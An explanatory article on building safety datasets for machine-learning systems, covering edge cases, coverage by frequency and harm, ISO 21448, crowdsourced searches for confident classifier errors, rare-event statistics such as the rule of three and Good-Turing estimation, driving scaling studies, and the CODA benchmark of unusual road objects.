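# Collecting safety training data from the open world: edge cases, coverage and curated benchmarks

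## Edge cases, coverage, and how a safety dataset differs from a benchmark

Machine-learning systems learn from examples and can fail in situations that those examples did not include. A car's automatic emergency braking, for instance, may mistake a road sign for the vehicle in front and brake on an open highway. This example comes from ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on hazards that arise in vehicles working as designed (ISO, 2022). The camera, wiring and brakes all work as intended, but the software misclassifies an unusual view. To prevent such errors, developers need examples of unusual views, many of which turn up in real use. Open-world collection means recording what happens in real use without a closed list of what may occur.

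An *edge case* is a situation that is rare in ordinary use and that a system may handle wrongly. Some paper titles use "corner case" to mean the same thing. The *long tail* is the many kinds of situations that are individually rare but together common enough to matter. One driver may never meet a loose horse on a motorway or a lorry carrying traffic lights, but a large fleet will keep meeting situations like these.

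A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. The images are darker, which changes the distribution of inputs p(x), but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian, so p(y|x), the relation between an input x and its correct label y, stays the same. They also distinguish two similar cases. For a car built for Europe, a rare European traffic sign that appears in only a few training images is a gap in the data, while a Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for, and more driving in Europe would not help with it.

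An *unknown unknown* is a kind of failure that developers have not thought of and so are not looking for. Computer scientists often use the phrase more narrowly. Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) applies it to examples on which a model is confident and wrong. These errors are measurable, since a classifier outputs a confidence score and a person can check the answer. The two senses differ because developers may already know about some of their model's confident errors, and the model may make a kind of error that nobody had thought of with low confidence.

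### Coverage by kind, by frequency and by harm

Coverage is the share of the situations a system meets in use that a dataset represents. It can be measured by kind of situation or by how often each kind occurs, and the two figures can differ greatly. Suppose a driving system meets 100 kinds of situation, and the ten most common make up 99% of its driving. A dataset that holds only those ten covers 10% of situations by kind and 99% by frequency.

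Suppose an error in a common situation does one unit of harm on average and an error in a rare one does 1,000. If we weight each kind of situation by its frequency times the harm of an error, the common kinds get 0.99 and the rare ones get 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The same dataset then covers 0.99 / 10.99, or about 9%, of the total weight. The numbers are invented, but the weighting follows ISO's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

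Coverage by frequency is the easiest to estimate, because a random sample of ordinary use is enough to start with. Estimating coverage by kind requires counting every kind of case, including those nobody has seen yet, and the count depends on how finely someone divides them. Coverage by harm matters most for safety, but estimating it involves both of these difficulties and also requires quantifying injuries that have not happened.

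### How average accuracy hides a dangerous failure

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisements do not appear beside it. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech (the paper's figure is lower) and the classifier errs on 5% of pages in each class, then 20,000 pages include 20 with hate speech, of which it misses one, and 19,980 harmless ones, of which it wrongly flags about 1,000. The paper prints a 95% error rate, but its totals only work with 5%. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 pages to find the one serious mistake. The classifier is 95% accurate, but a program that passed every page would be 99.9% accurate and stop no hate speech.

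The average is even less informative about a rare kind of example within a rare class. Attenberg and colleagues mention real web pages that express hatred of dwarves or of data miners. Suppose that 2% of hate speech has targets the developers never considered, and that the classifier misses all of it. In a million pages, that means 20 misses instead of the one expected at the usual 5% error rate. Total errors rise from 50,000 to 50,019, and accuracy falls from 95% to 94.998%. Even accuracy on hate speech alone falls only to 93.1%, which a developer might attribute to noise.

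Such errors also tend to go unnoticed. A bank learns of a missed card fraud when the customer complains, but a firm that lets a hateful page through usually never finds out.

### Training sets, benchmarks and safety datasets

Nobody can write a complete set of rules for what counts as a pedestrian, which is one reason developers train on examples. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that the examples do not replace the missing specification. A training set is necessarily incomplete, and even a perfectly representative one may hold too few safety-critical cases, because those are often rarer among the inputs. A safety dataset is collected to train or test a system on situations in which an error could cause harm, so it is deliberately unrepresentative. A curated benchmark is a fixed set of test items, selected or written by its makers,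 that developers use to score and compare systems.

| | Standard training set | Curated benchmark | Safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training on a task as it usually occurs | Scoring and comparing systems | Training or testing where an error could cause harm |
| How items are sampled | In bulk, from plentiful sources | By the makers' choice or invention | By triggers, searches and people, with a random sample beside them |
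| Treatment of rare items | As scarce as in the source, sometimes lost in cleaning | Present if the makers thought of them | Over-represented, with a record of how rare they are |
| Labelling | Fixed classes, often one label per item | Fixed answers, or an automatic judge | Classes that can grow, several labellers, a note of severity |
| How often it changes | When developers retrain | Seldom, since changes spoil comparison | Continually, as new failures come in |
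| What a good score proves | The system has learned the usual cases | The system does well on these items | The system handles the hazards found so far |

The table's columns describe ideal types. A team can, for example, freeze part of a safety dataset and publish it as a benchmark. With language models, most of what the field calls safety datasets belongs in the middle column. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 144 openly available text datasets on large language model safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 112 were intended for evaluation, and only 6 consist of good exchanges between users and models, created for training. Researchers, mostly the ones who published the datasets, wrote about half of them by hand. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 were generated entirely by language models. Very few of the 144 contain natural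 conversations with users, and 113 are in English only.

### The steps of building a safety dataset

A team has to decide which signals to record, and it must also keep the context a labeller will need, because information missing from the log can't be restored later. That context might be the seconds before a car brakes or the earlier messages in a conversation.

Nobody can store and label everything, so a trigger (a rule or small model) decides which moments to save. It might fire when a driver brakes hard, when two models disagree, or when a classifier's confidence is low. Any trigger is limited by what its designer had in mind. Attenberg and colleagues point out that the common method of choosing the items on which a model is least certain tends to miss confident errors. Saving a random sample of ordinary use as well partly corrects for this, and also shows how common each situation is.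 The team must store the sampling rates with the items. If it saves every hard-braking event and one ordinary moment in 10,000, each saved ordinary moment represents 10,000 moments, while each braking event represents one.

Teams then clean the data, which includes removing near-duplicates. A car that waits a minute at a red light and records ten frames a second yields 600 nearly identical images, which waste labelling effort and make the dataset look larger than it is. But if the similarity threshold is too loose, this step can delete one of two real accidents that look alike. Teams also blur faces and number plates and strip names from text to protect the people they recorded. But a blurred face changes how a pedestrian looks to a detector, and a deleted detail may have been what made a request dangerous.

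Labellers need a "none of these" option. If the only choices are car, cyclist and pedestrian, a loose horse gets labelled as a cyclist and is lost among the real ones. Someone also has to review the "none of these" examples regularly, group the ones that recur and add classes for them, so that unknown kinds of situation become known.

One label per item is often not enough, so several people label each item and the team decides in advance how to handle disagreements. A majority vote is simple but can overrule the one labeller who noticed the hazard. Sending every item with even one "dangerous" vote to an expert is more expensive but misses fewer hazards. Not all disagreement is error. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that when demographic groups systematically rate the same scenario differently, the disagreement shows whose values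 the labels favour. This is a reason to keep the individual votes as well as the final label.

Finally, the team separates training data from test data. In the practice Hodge and colleagues describe for safety-critical systems, developers see only the training set while the model learns, and independent testers verify the result. All data from one drive, patient or user should go into the same set. Two frames from one drive share a street, a camera and the weather, so a model can do well on the second because it saw the first in training. Once developers have used test items to repair a failure, those items no longer measure how the system handles something new, and the team has to collect others.

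### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 gives vehicle engineers a way to state the purpose of collecting this data. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing is broken, because the specification has a gap or the technology is not good enough. It calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards the "safety of the intended functionality". A "triggering condition" is the circumstance in a scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour, and is unrelated to the triggers that select recordings. In the braking example, the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

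Engineers sort scenarios into four areas, which *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) numbers: known and safe (1), known and hazardous (2), unknown and hazardous (3), and unknown and safe (4). Identifying a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it moves it to area 1. The road sign stays in area 3 until a car brakes for it and somebody examines the recording. It then remains in area 2 until the developers have changed the system and shown that the change works.

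The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3, which require different evidence. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. ISO's example targets include an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

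The weak point is that nobody knows how large area 3 is. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard lists 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. A team can therefore count the scenarios it has moved out of area 3 but can't tell what fraction of the total they were. If the team finds new hazards less often, that may be because few are left or because it keeps searching in the same places.

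*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes a different criticism, that the standard presumes developers can write complete-enough specifications before deployment. Roads change after deployment, and new vehicles and signs add scenarios to area 3. The standard's 2022 edition partly addresses this with a clause on the operation phase, when customers are already using the function, and gives field monitoring of incidents as an example activity.

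### "Beat the Machine": paying people to find confident errors

Waiting for cases in area 3 to turn up is slow, and Attenberg and colleagues tried paying people to look for them. They used two web page classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, submitted the addresses of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. Workers earned a token amount for submitting a page and up to 50 cents if the classifier misclassified it. Separate, trusted judges decided whether it had.

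The first designs did not work well. Workers waited minutes or hours for a verdict and could not tell whether they were doing well, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's output immediately. Workers then looked for easy mistakes, harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, and some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers fixed much of this by splitting the task by type of error, which let the system immediately reject a page that the classifier had already flagged. In the last version, the bonus grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

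For comparison, the researchers drew a random sample of pages spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. This was the usual quality check, and it finds more errors than a plain random sample. Inspectors found errors in 16% of those pages for adult content and 9% for hate speech. Among the pages that paid workers submitted, the rates were more than 25% and 27%. The errors that workers found were also more severe, which matters more than the higher rates. A quarter of them were pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence, while the errors in the random sample were mostly near misses. The researchers could have found more errors with the quality check by sampling more from the low-confidence range, but they would have found even fewer confident errors.

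A new model trained on some of the workers' finds could classify others fairly accurately, which suggests that the original classifier failed systematically on some kinds of input rather than only on isolated cases. This model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' finds, so each method found mistakes that the other missed.

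These percentages measure the yield of a search, not the error rate in use. Workers choose which pages to submit, and the procedure doesn't measure how often such pages appear in real traffic. The researchers also did not demonstrate a better classifier. They left retraining largely open and warned that filling a training set with a model's worst mistakes can damage the model. A later method, in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, guides the search by giving workers a readable rule that approximates the model's confident decisions and challenging them to find where it fails.

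### What benchmarks do well, and what 210 of them leave out

Unlike a stream of field data, a fixed benchmark lets two laboratories run the same items and compare results, and lets one laboratory rerun them after every change to see whether something got worse. It costs little compared with a fleet of cars or a panel of labellers. It can also include dangerous cases that are too rare or too harmful to wait for, such as a request for help with a weapon.

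Safety results are comparable only if developers use the same tests. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 releases of leading language models as of July 2024 and found safety results for 16, of which 11 drew on undisclosed company data. Across the 29 releases, developers used 14 open safety datasets, six of them only once.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk each one tests. Of these, 170 test for predefined, well-understood risks with predetermined prompts or templates. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, 5 cover problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treated as safety matters (such as distribution shift), and 2 look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. The sorting depends on the reviewers' judgement, and part of the imbalance is inherent to benchmarks, because nobody can write a test item for a failure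 that nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues accept that no one can list every risk, but they want more money and effort to go into open-ended searches. The low count in the last group is a good reason not to treat a set of high scores as evidence about unknown unknowns, though it is a poor reason to blame any single benchmark.

The benchmarks' weak treatment of severity is harder to excuse, because the makers of a fixed test can still grade harm. In 166 of the 210 benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those justify the levels by prior research, industry standards or usage policies. Most of the benchmarks (143) also test single exchanges in isolation, although much real use runs over many turns.

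Even a benchmark that the reviewers praise has limits of this sort. AIR 2024 draws its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and shows that the most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covered 71% of AIR 2024's detailed categories. This figure measures coverage by kind of risk, against a list that institutions had already written.

Yu and colleagues recommend combining failure rates with estimates of how often each kind of request occurs in real use, because models with the same benchmark score can fail at different rates in use. For example, two hypothetical models each fail 5% of a benchmark split evenly between two topics. The first fails 9% of requests on topic A and 1% on topic B, while the second fails 1% on A and 9% on B. If a million real requests include 1,000 on topic A and 10 on topic B, the first model fails about 90 times and the second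 about 11.

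## How much data it takes to meet rare events

A team has to record long enough to encounter a rare failure before they can collect an example of it or weight it by how often it happens. The time this takes depends on how rare the failure is and how many other kinds of rare event there are.

### The rule of three

Suppose an event happens on any given trip with probability p, independently of other trips. The chance of not seeing it in n trips is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, so pn has to be ln 20, or about 3, and n has to be about 3/p. An event that happens on average once in 10,000 trips therefore takes about 30,000 trips to see with 95% confidence. After 10,000 trips, there is still a 37% chance of not having seen it.

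One example is rarely enough to train on. If an event has probability p of occurring on each trip, a 95% chance of collecting at least ten examples requires about 15.7/p trips, or 157,000 trips for an event that occurs on one trip in 10,000.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three* and mostly use it in reverse. If n trips pass without the event, they can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. A sample of 100,000 chatbot conversations with no failures therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 1 in 33,000 at that confidence level, but provides little information about lower rates. The same limit applies to the samples of real traffic on which OpenAI tests its models.

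In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure and C is the required confidence, the cars must drive n = ln(1 − C) / ln R miles without a failure. The rule of three approximates this formula at 95% confidence. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule gives about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the same speed, 3,000 cars would take about five months. The required distance falls to 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

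The 275 million miles are a lower bound, because they assume that nobody dies during the test. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. If a car really is 20% safer than human drivers, they would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. If the car is only 5% safer, they would need 215 billion. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

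These mileages are for measuring the overall death rate, which combines many kinds of accident. A developer who wants to train on those accidents needs examples of each kind, and each kind is rarer than fatal accidents overall.

### Two worlds with the same rate of edge cases

In two hypothetical worlds, a car meets an edge case once per 1,000 trips. World A has 10 kinds of edge case, each occurring once in 10,000 trips. World B has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 million trips. A developer who records a million trips in either world gets about 1,000 edge cases.

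| After a million trips | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sightings of each kind | 100 | 0.1 |
| Kinds seen at least once | 10 of 10 | about 952 of 10,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 0 | about 905 |
| Share of edge-case probability still unseen | practically none | about 90% |
| Edge-case failures left if developers fix every kind seen | practically none | 1 per 1,105 trips |

In world B, the chance of not meeting a particular kind of failure in a million trips is e^(−0.1), or 90%. After those trips, the developer has 1,000 recordings of edge cases and has fixed 952 kinds of failure, but has reduced the failure rate by less than a tenth. By the rule of three, the developer would need 30 million trips for a 95% chance of meeting any given kind, and about 500 of the 10,000 kinds would still be missing. A 95% chance of meeting every kind would require about 122 million trips,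 compared with about 53,000 in world A.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the car will meet each kind about ten times in a billion miles of testing, and with luck the developers will fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the car will meet only about 1% of them in the same distance, and fixing those will lengthen the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

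### Estimating the probability of what nobody has seen

A developer who does not know which world the car is in can check how often each kind of edge case recurs in the recordings. In world A every kind turns up repeatedly, while in world B almost every kind that turns up does so only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses this difference. It estimates the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trips, n.

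The estimate follows from the probability that a kind turns up exactly once in n trips, which is n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) for a kind with probability pᵢ. Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the expected total probability of the kinds that n − 1 trips would have missed. In world B, about 905 kinds appear once, so the estimate is 905 divided by a million, or about 0.0009. The true figure, 90% of 1 in 1,000, is also about 0.0009. In world A, no kind appears only once, and the estimate is correctly zero.

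Nobody knows how many of ISO 21448's unknown hazardous scenarios there are, but this estimate gives their combined probability without a list of them. It does not show how many kinds there are or how much harm they would do. A combined probability of 0.0009 could come from 9,000 kinds at 1 in 10 million each or 9 million kinds at 1 in 10 billion each.

It also rests on four assumptions, all of which real driving can violate:

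- **Independent draws.** If 50 cars pass the same overturned lorry, a kind that the fleet met once is counted 50 times. It no longer appears as a kind seen once, and the estimate comes out too low.
- **A stable world.** Recordings from before a new type of scooter goes on sale contain no hint of how often cars will meet it.
- **An agreed definition of "kind".** If labellers in world A treat every combination of street, weather and time of day as a separate kind, they get about 1,000 kinds seen once, and the estimate rises from zero to 0.001.
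- **Notice taken of each new kind.** Suppose the recording system in world B overlooks half of the kinds because they cause no hard braking. About 452 kinds then appear once, and the estimate drops to 0.00045. The true probability of the kinds that the developer has not noticed is 0.00095, more than twice that.

The last kind of mistake is the most dangerous, because poor detection makes the estimate look better. Developers should therefore calculate the estimate from a random sample that people have checked closely, even though such a sample contains fewer edge cases than one collected by triggers.

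### The heavy tail and the curse of rarity

Koopman argues that real driving may be more like world B. Developers usually drive until something fails, fix it and drive on. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that this process might never reach acceptable safety if surprises have a "heavy tail", meaning that the rare ones together carry a large part of the total risk. The car improves quickly at first because each fix removes a common failure. The failure rate then levels off as the remaining fixes remove failures that would hardly ever have recurred.

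Nobody has counted the kinds of edge case, and in the 2018 slides Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives a reason to expect a great many kinds: ordinary things can combine into an edge case. A person with a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may cross, but a person holding a movable stop sign is a road worker, and the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. A training set may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs and still lack the second scene. Twenty features that can each be present or absent make about a million combinations, though most of them call for no special response.

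The argument depends on how many situations a single fix repairs. Koopman assumes that fixing one surprise does nothing for the others. If the 10,000 kinds in world B instead fell into families of 10, and training on one member taught the car to handle the whole family, each family would occur once in a million trips. A million trips would then leave 37% of the edge-case probability unseen instead of 90%. With families of 100, they would leave almost none unseen. Some generalisation like this is likely, since a car that has learned to stop for a loose horse may well stop for a cow. How much occurs in practice has to be measured, and Koopman points out that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the failure it was meant for.

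In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that the difficulty comes from rare events in an environment with a vast number of variables, and that the shape of the distribution is not essential. Most recordings contain almost no information about these events, so a network has trouble learning from the events even when the data includes them.

Their argument concerns the gradient, the average over training examples of how each parameter of the network should change. Let Y be one example's contribution to the gradient, and let B be the set of safety-critical events, with probability P(B). If the contributions of ordinary examples average to zero, a developer can replace them with zeros without changing the expected gradient μ. The variance per example then becomes E[Y²·1_B] − μ², where 1_B is 1 for critical events and 0 for the rest. If critical and ordinary examples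 make contributions of similar size, this equals P(B)·E[Y²] − μ², which is at most P(B) times the original variance. Leaving the ordinary examples in therefore multiplies the variance by at least 1/P(B), which is a million if one example in a million is critical.

Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ P(B), so the variance is inversely proportional to the probability. They also say the assumption of similar size fits best at the start of training. Once a network handles ordinary scenes well, those scenes contribute little to the gradient and add less noise. Removing ordinary examples removes their noise, but it doesn't make rare events easier to collect, and the accuracy of the remaining average still depends on how many critical examples the developer has.

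In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) argued that the critical set has to contain near misses as well as crashes, because a network needs to see which actions avoided a crash and which caused one. Both kinds of event are scarce. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, used surveillance videos as a source of real crashes because the standard datasets of vehicle movements contain so few.

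The two arguments are compatible because one concerns training and the other concerns data collection. The shape of the distribution matters a great deal for collection, even if it matters less for training. In world A, an edge case that occurs once in 10,000 trips can still get lost among ordinary examples during training, which is the problem Liu and Feng describe, but a developer who searches the recordings will find many examples of it. In world B, most kinds of edge case are missing from the recordings, and no training method can restore them.

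### What scaling studies measure

If driving models generalise well from ordinary data, a large volume of it might be enough. Several recent studies have measured how performance changes with scale, usually by fitting a power law, L ∝ x^c, where L is the error, x is the amount of data and c is a negative exponent. Ten times the data halves the error if c is −0.3, but reduces it by only a fifth if c is −0.1. At −0.1, reducing the error by 5% takes about 1.7 times the data.

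*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports on models trained at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. The models learned to predict from camera images the path the human driver took over the next three seconds. The researchers kept the training and test regions geographically separate, so a model could not do well by remembering a street. They also kept the mix of conditions constant at every size, with about 84% of the data from daytime and 5% from snow or ice. The experiment therefore tests the effect of volume alone, and the researchers say they did not look for the most informative data. They fitted separate curves for lane keeping, lane changes and turns, and larger models improved faster on all three once there was a lot of data.

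These manoeuvres are common, however. Even lane changes, the least frequent, make up 3% of the data. The whole dataset covers a little over 400,000 kilometres, or about 250,000 miles. At the American rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.5 crashes over that distance, and about 0.01 in the test set, which is 2% of the total. Error on such a test set measures how closely a model imitates ordinary driving, but the set contains almost no data for measuring crashes.

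Average error can also keep falling while error on rare cases stays the same. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 is an edge case, that errors on edge cases and ordinary scenes start equal, and that more data helps only with ordinary scenes. When the error on ordinary scenes halves, the average falls by 49.95%. The ordinary error would have to halve about seven times before edge cases made up even a tenth of the average. If each halving takes ten times as much data, seven halvings would take ten million times the original amount. Until then, the curve of average error against data would look almost exactly like a power law.

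Tests in which the model drives are more relevant. In an *open-loop* test, researchers compare a model's predictions with a recording, while in a *closed-loop* test the model controls a simulated car and its actions affect what happens next. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that closed-loop failures fall as a power law as pretraining computation increases, and suggests that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. Models that predicted better also failed less, which is evidence against dismissing average error altogether. But this result relates failures to computation rather than hours of driving, and a total count of failures mostly reflects the kinds that happen often in the simulator.

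The realism of the simulated traffic is a further limit. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, write that models calibrated on real driving often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent rare behaviour poorly. They propose a formula with one or two parameters that fits the randomness of human and automated driving, especially in the tail. If it holds up, it would make simulated drivers more realistic, but it describes variation in driver behaviour and would not add rare objects and events such as horses, floods or hand-held stop signs to a simulation.

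*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) breaks closed-loop results down by manoeuvre. Results for most manoeuvres follow a power law closely as the number of training scenes grows. Results for reversing, which is rare, vary widely, although there are no collisions once the model has trained on 5,000 scenes. By the rule of three, no collisions in 30 reversing tests (an invented number) would still be compatible with a collision rate of 10%. The scaling studies give good reason to expect that more data will improve ordinary driving, and some reason to expect fewer failures overall. They do not establish how fast performance on rare events improves, because that requires enough of those events to fit a curve.

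### What targeted sampling changes

Triggers and mining let a developer label only the most promising trips. Suppose a fleet makes 100 million trips and an event occurs once in 10 million, so the recordings contain about 10 examples. Labelling 10,000 random trips would find 0.001 examples on average. A trigger that catches 90% of the events and fires by mistake on one trip in 10,000 would select about 9 real examples and 10,000 ordinary trips. That is 9,000 times as many examples for roughly the same labelling effort. Waymo did this kind of search when it selected rare scenes from 6.4 million miles of driving.

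The cars still have to make the trips. After one million trips instead of 100 million, there is a 90% chance that the event has not happened yet, so even a perfect trigger would find nothing. A trigger that catches a share r of the events changes the rule of three to n ≈ 3/(pr), so one that catches half of them doubles the driving required. If a trigger does not respond to a kind of event at all, r is zero and no amount of driving is enough. Targeted sampling is therefore very good at collecting more examples of known kinds, but it finds unknown unknowns only if they happen to set off a trigger designed for something else, such as hard braking.

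Selection also distorts frequencies. A model trained mostly on pedestrians who step into the road may brake for everyone on the pavement, and Liu and Feng warn that overestimating dangerous behaviour makes a car too cautious. For testing, a developer can correct the distortion with *importance sampling*, which means deliberately drawing rare cases and weighting each by its real probability divided by its probability in the sample. This works well with a few variables, but the weights for each variable multiply together, which causes problems when there are many. If the weights for one factor have a mean square of 1.5, those for 20 independent factors have a mean square of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and a few heavily weighted cases can determine the result. According to Liu and Feng, this is why most such tests use short scenes with few moving road users.

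### Recognising the unfamiliar while driving

If a million trips can leave 90% of the edge-case probability unseen, the car will meet most kinds of edge case for the first time in use. Koopman concluded in 2018 that the car therefore needs to detect when it is facing a surprise, which engineers call *out-of-distribution detection*. A typical detector calculates how much an input differs from the training data, or how uncertain the model is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The car can then slow down, stop or ask a person for help. Hodge and colleagues add that developers need a plan for responding to alarms, including how to assess them and correct their causes, so the detector can also trigger data collection.

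False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a detector in world B catches 90% of the unseen edge cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of other trips. In a million trips, it would catch about 814 of the 905 edge cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 13 would be real. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more edge cases. The 90% catch rate is also hard to measure, because testers have no examples of unseen kinds. They can withhold some known kinds from training and test the detector on those, but the result depends on how closely they resemble the unseen kinds.

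Some failures may occur on inputs that look familiar. Hodge and colleagues distinguish gaps in the data from regions where the data were adequate but the model failed to learn from them. A detector that only compares inputs with the training set has no basis for flagging inputs from those regions. The road worker with the stop sign is similarly difficult to detect because the picture shows familiar things in a new arrangement. Koopman considers the problem of knowing when to ask for help far from solved, since learned models tend to be overconfident in just these situations.

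Robotaxi companies already rely on remote staff for some of these cases. An alarm is useful only if it gives staff enough time to understand the scene, which according to Koopman can take tens of seconds or longer, and if they can then do something about it. Staffing is difficult because many cars can meet the same edge case at once, as when a power cut puts out a city's traffic lights. A team large enough for the average number of requests may then be far too small. Such events also undermine statistics that treat trips as independent.

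## CODA: object detectors trained on standard driving datasets meet unusual objects

An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises in a camera image and labels it with a category from a fixed list, such as "car" or "cyclist". A runaway tyre is usually not on the list. In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how much detectors miss as a result. The researchers, from Huawei and two universities, collected 1,500 real road scenes containing 5,937 unusual objects. They then used these scenes to test detectors trained on large standard driving datasets.

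### Finding unusual objects in a million scenes

CODA includes only objects that were both risky and novel. An object was risky if it blocked, or was about to block, a path the car might take. It was novel if it fell outside six common classes (pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle) or was an unusual example of one of them.

Most of CODA's scenes come from ONCE, a dataset of a million scenes from Chinese cities. That is too many for people to look through, so the researchers automated the search. The program starts with data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, because lidar can detect an object in the road even if no model can identify it. The program deletes the points at ground level and groups the rest into objects. Two neighbouring points count as the same object unless one lies well behind the other, which the program judges from the angle between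 the laser beam and the line joining the points. It then draws a box around each object in the camera image and discards boxes that are mostly buildings, plants or other background. Finally, it discards any box in which a detector trained on millions of other scenes finds a common object.

This left about 100,000 scenes. People reviewed them and kept 1,057, or about one in 1,000 of the original million. Another 309 scenes come from KITTI, recorded in Germany, and 134 from nuScenes, recorded in Singapore. Those datasets are smaller and already had labels for uncommon objects, so the researchers selected scenes from them by hand. A model that matches images to text generated initial labels, one person corrected the labels and boxes, and two others checked the result. Objects that nobody could classify went into a "misc" class.

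More than 90% of the objects in CODA belong to new classes, and the rest are unusual examples of common ones. CODA has 34 classes, including dogs and pushchairs, but most of the objects are traffic equipment such as cones and barriers. Some classes have only a few examples.

The search itself misses many unusual objects. Li and colleagues tested it on the KITTI scenes, which people had selected without it, and it found 45% of the large unusual objects and 24% of the medium-sized ones. Such scenes are therefore probably more common in ONCE than one in 1,000. The search is also unlikely to find potholes or oil spills, because the program deletes everything at ground level.

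### What the detectors missed

Recall is the share of labelled objects that a detector finds. The detector's box rarely matches the labelled box exactly, so researchers calculate the *intersection over union*, the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one covers. *Average recall*, the main measure in CODA, is the mean of the recall at ten intersection-over-union cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95. A box that scores 0.72 passes five of the cut-offs, so a detector could find every object and still have an average recall of 50% if all its boxes were that rough.

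CODA labels only the unusual objects, so a correct box around an ordinary parked car would count as a mistake. Li and colleagues therefore did not rely on precision, the share of a detector's boxes that are correct. The drawback of recall is that a detector can raise it by drawing more boxes.

| Detector (training dataset) | Ordinary test set | CODA, all objects | CODA, common classes | CODA, new classes |
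|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (BDD100K) | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 9.7% |
| RetinaNet (SODA10M) | 50.7% | 11.9% | 28.7% | – |
| Sparse R-CNN (Waymo) | 49.8% | 10.1% | 29.5% | 7.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN (SODA10M) | 51.6% | 8.3% | 27.2% | – |
| ORE (SODA10M) | 59.7% | 8.3% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| Cascade Swin (Waymo) | 49.0% | 5.4% | 21.8% | 4.3% |

The "all objects" column ignores labels, so a box around a pushchair counts even if the detector labels it a car. Even so, the best detector's average recall was only 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on its ordinary test set. At the most lenient cut-off, 0.50, it found 23.2% of the objects. When it was limited to ten boxes per image, including those for ordinary traffic, its average recall fell to 4.8%.

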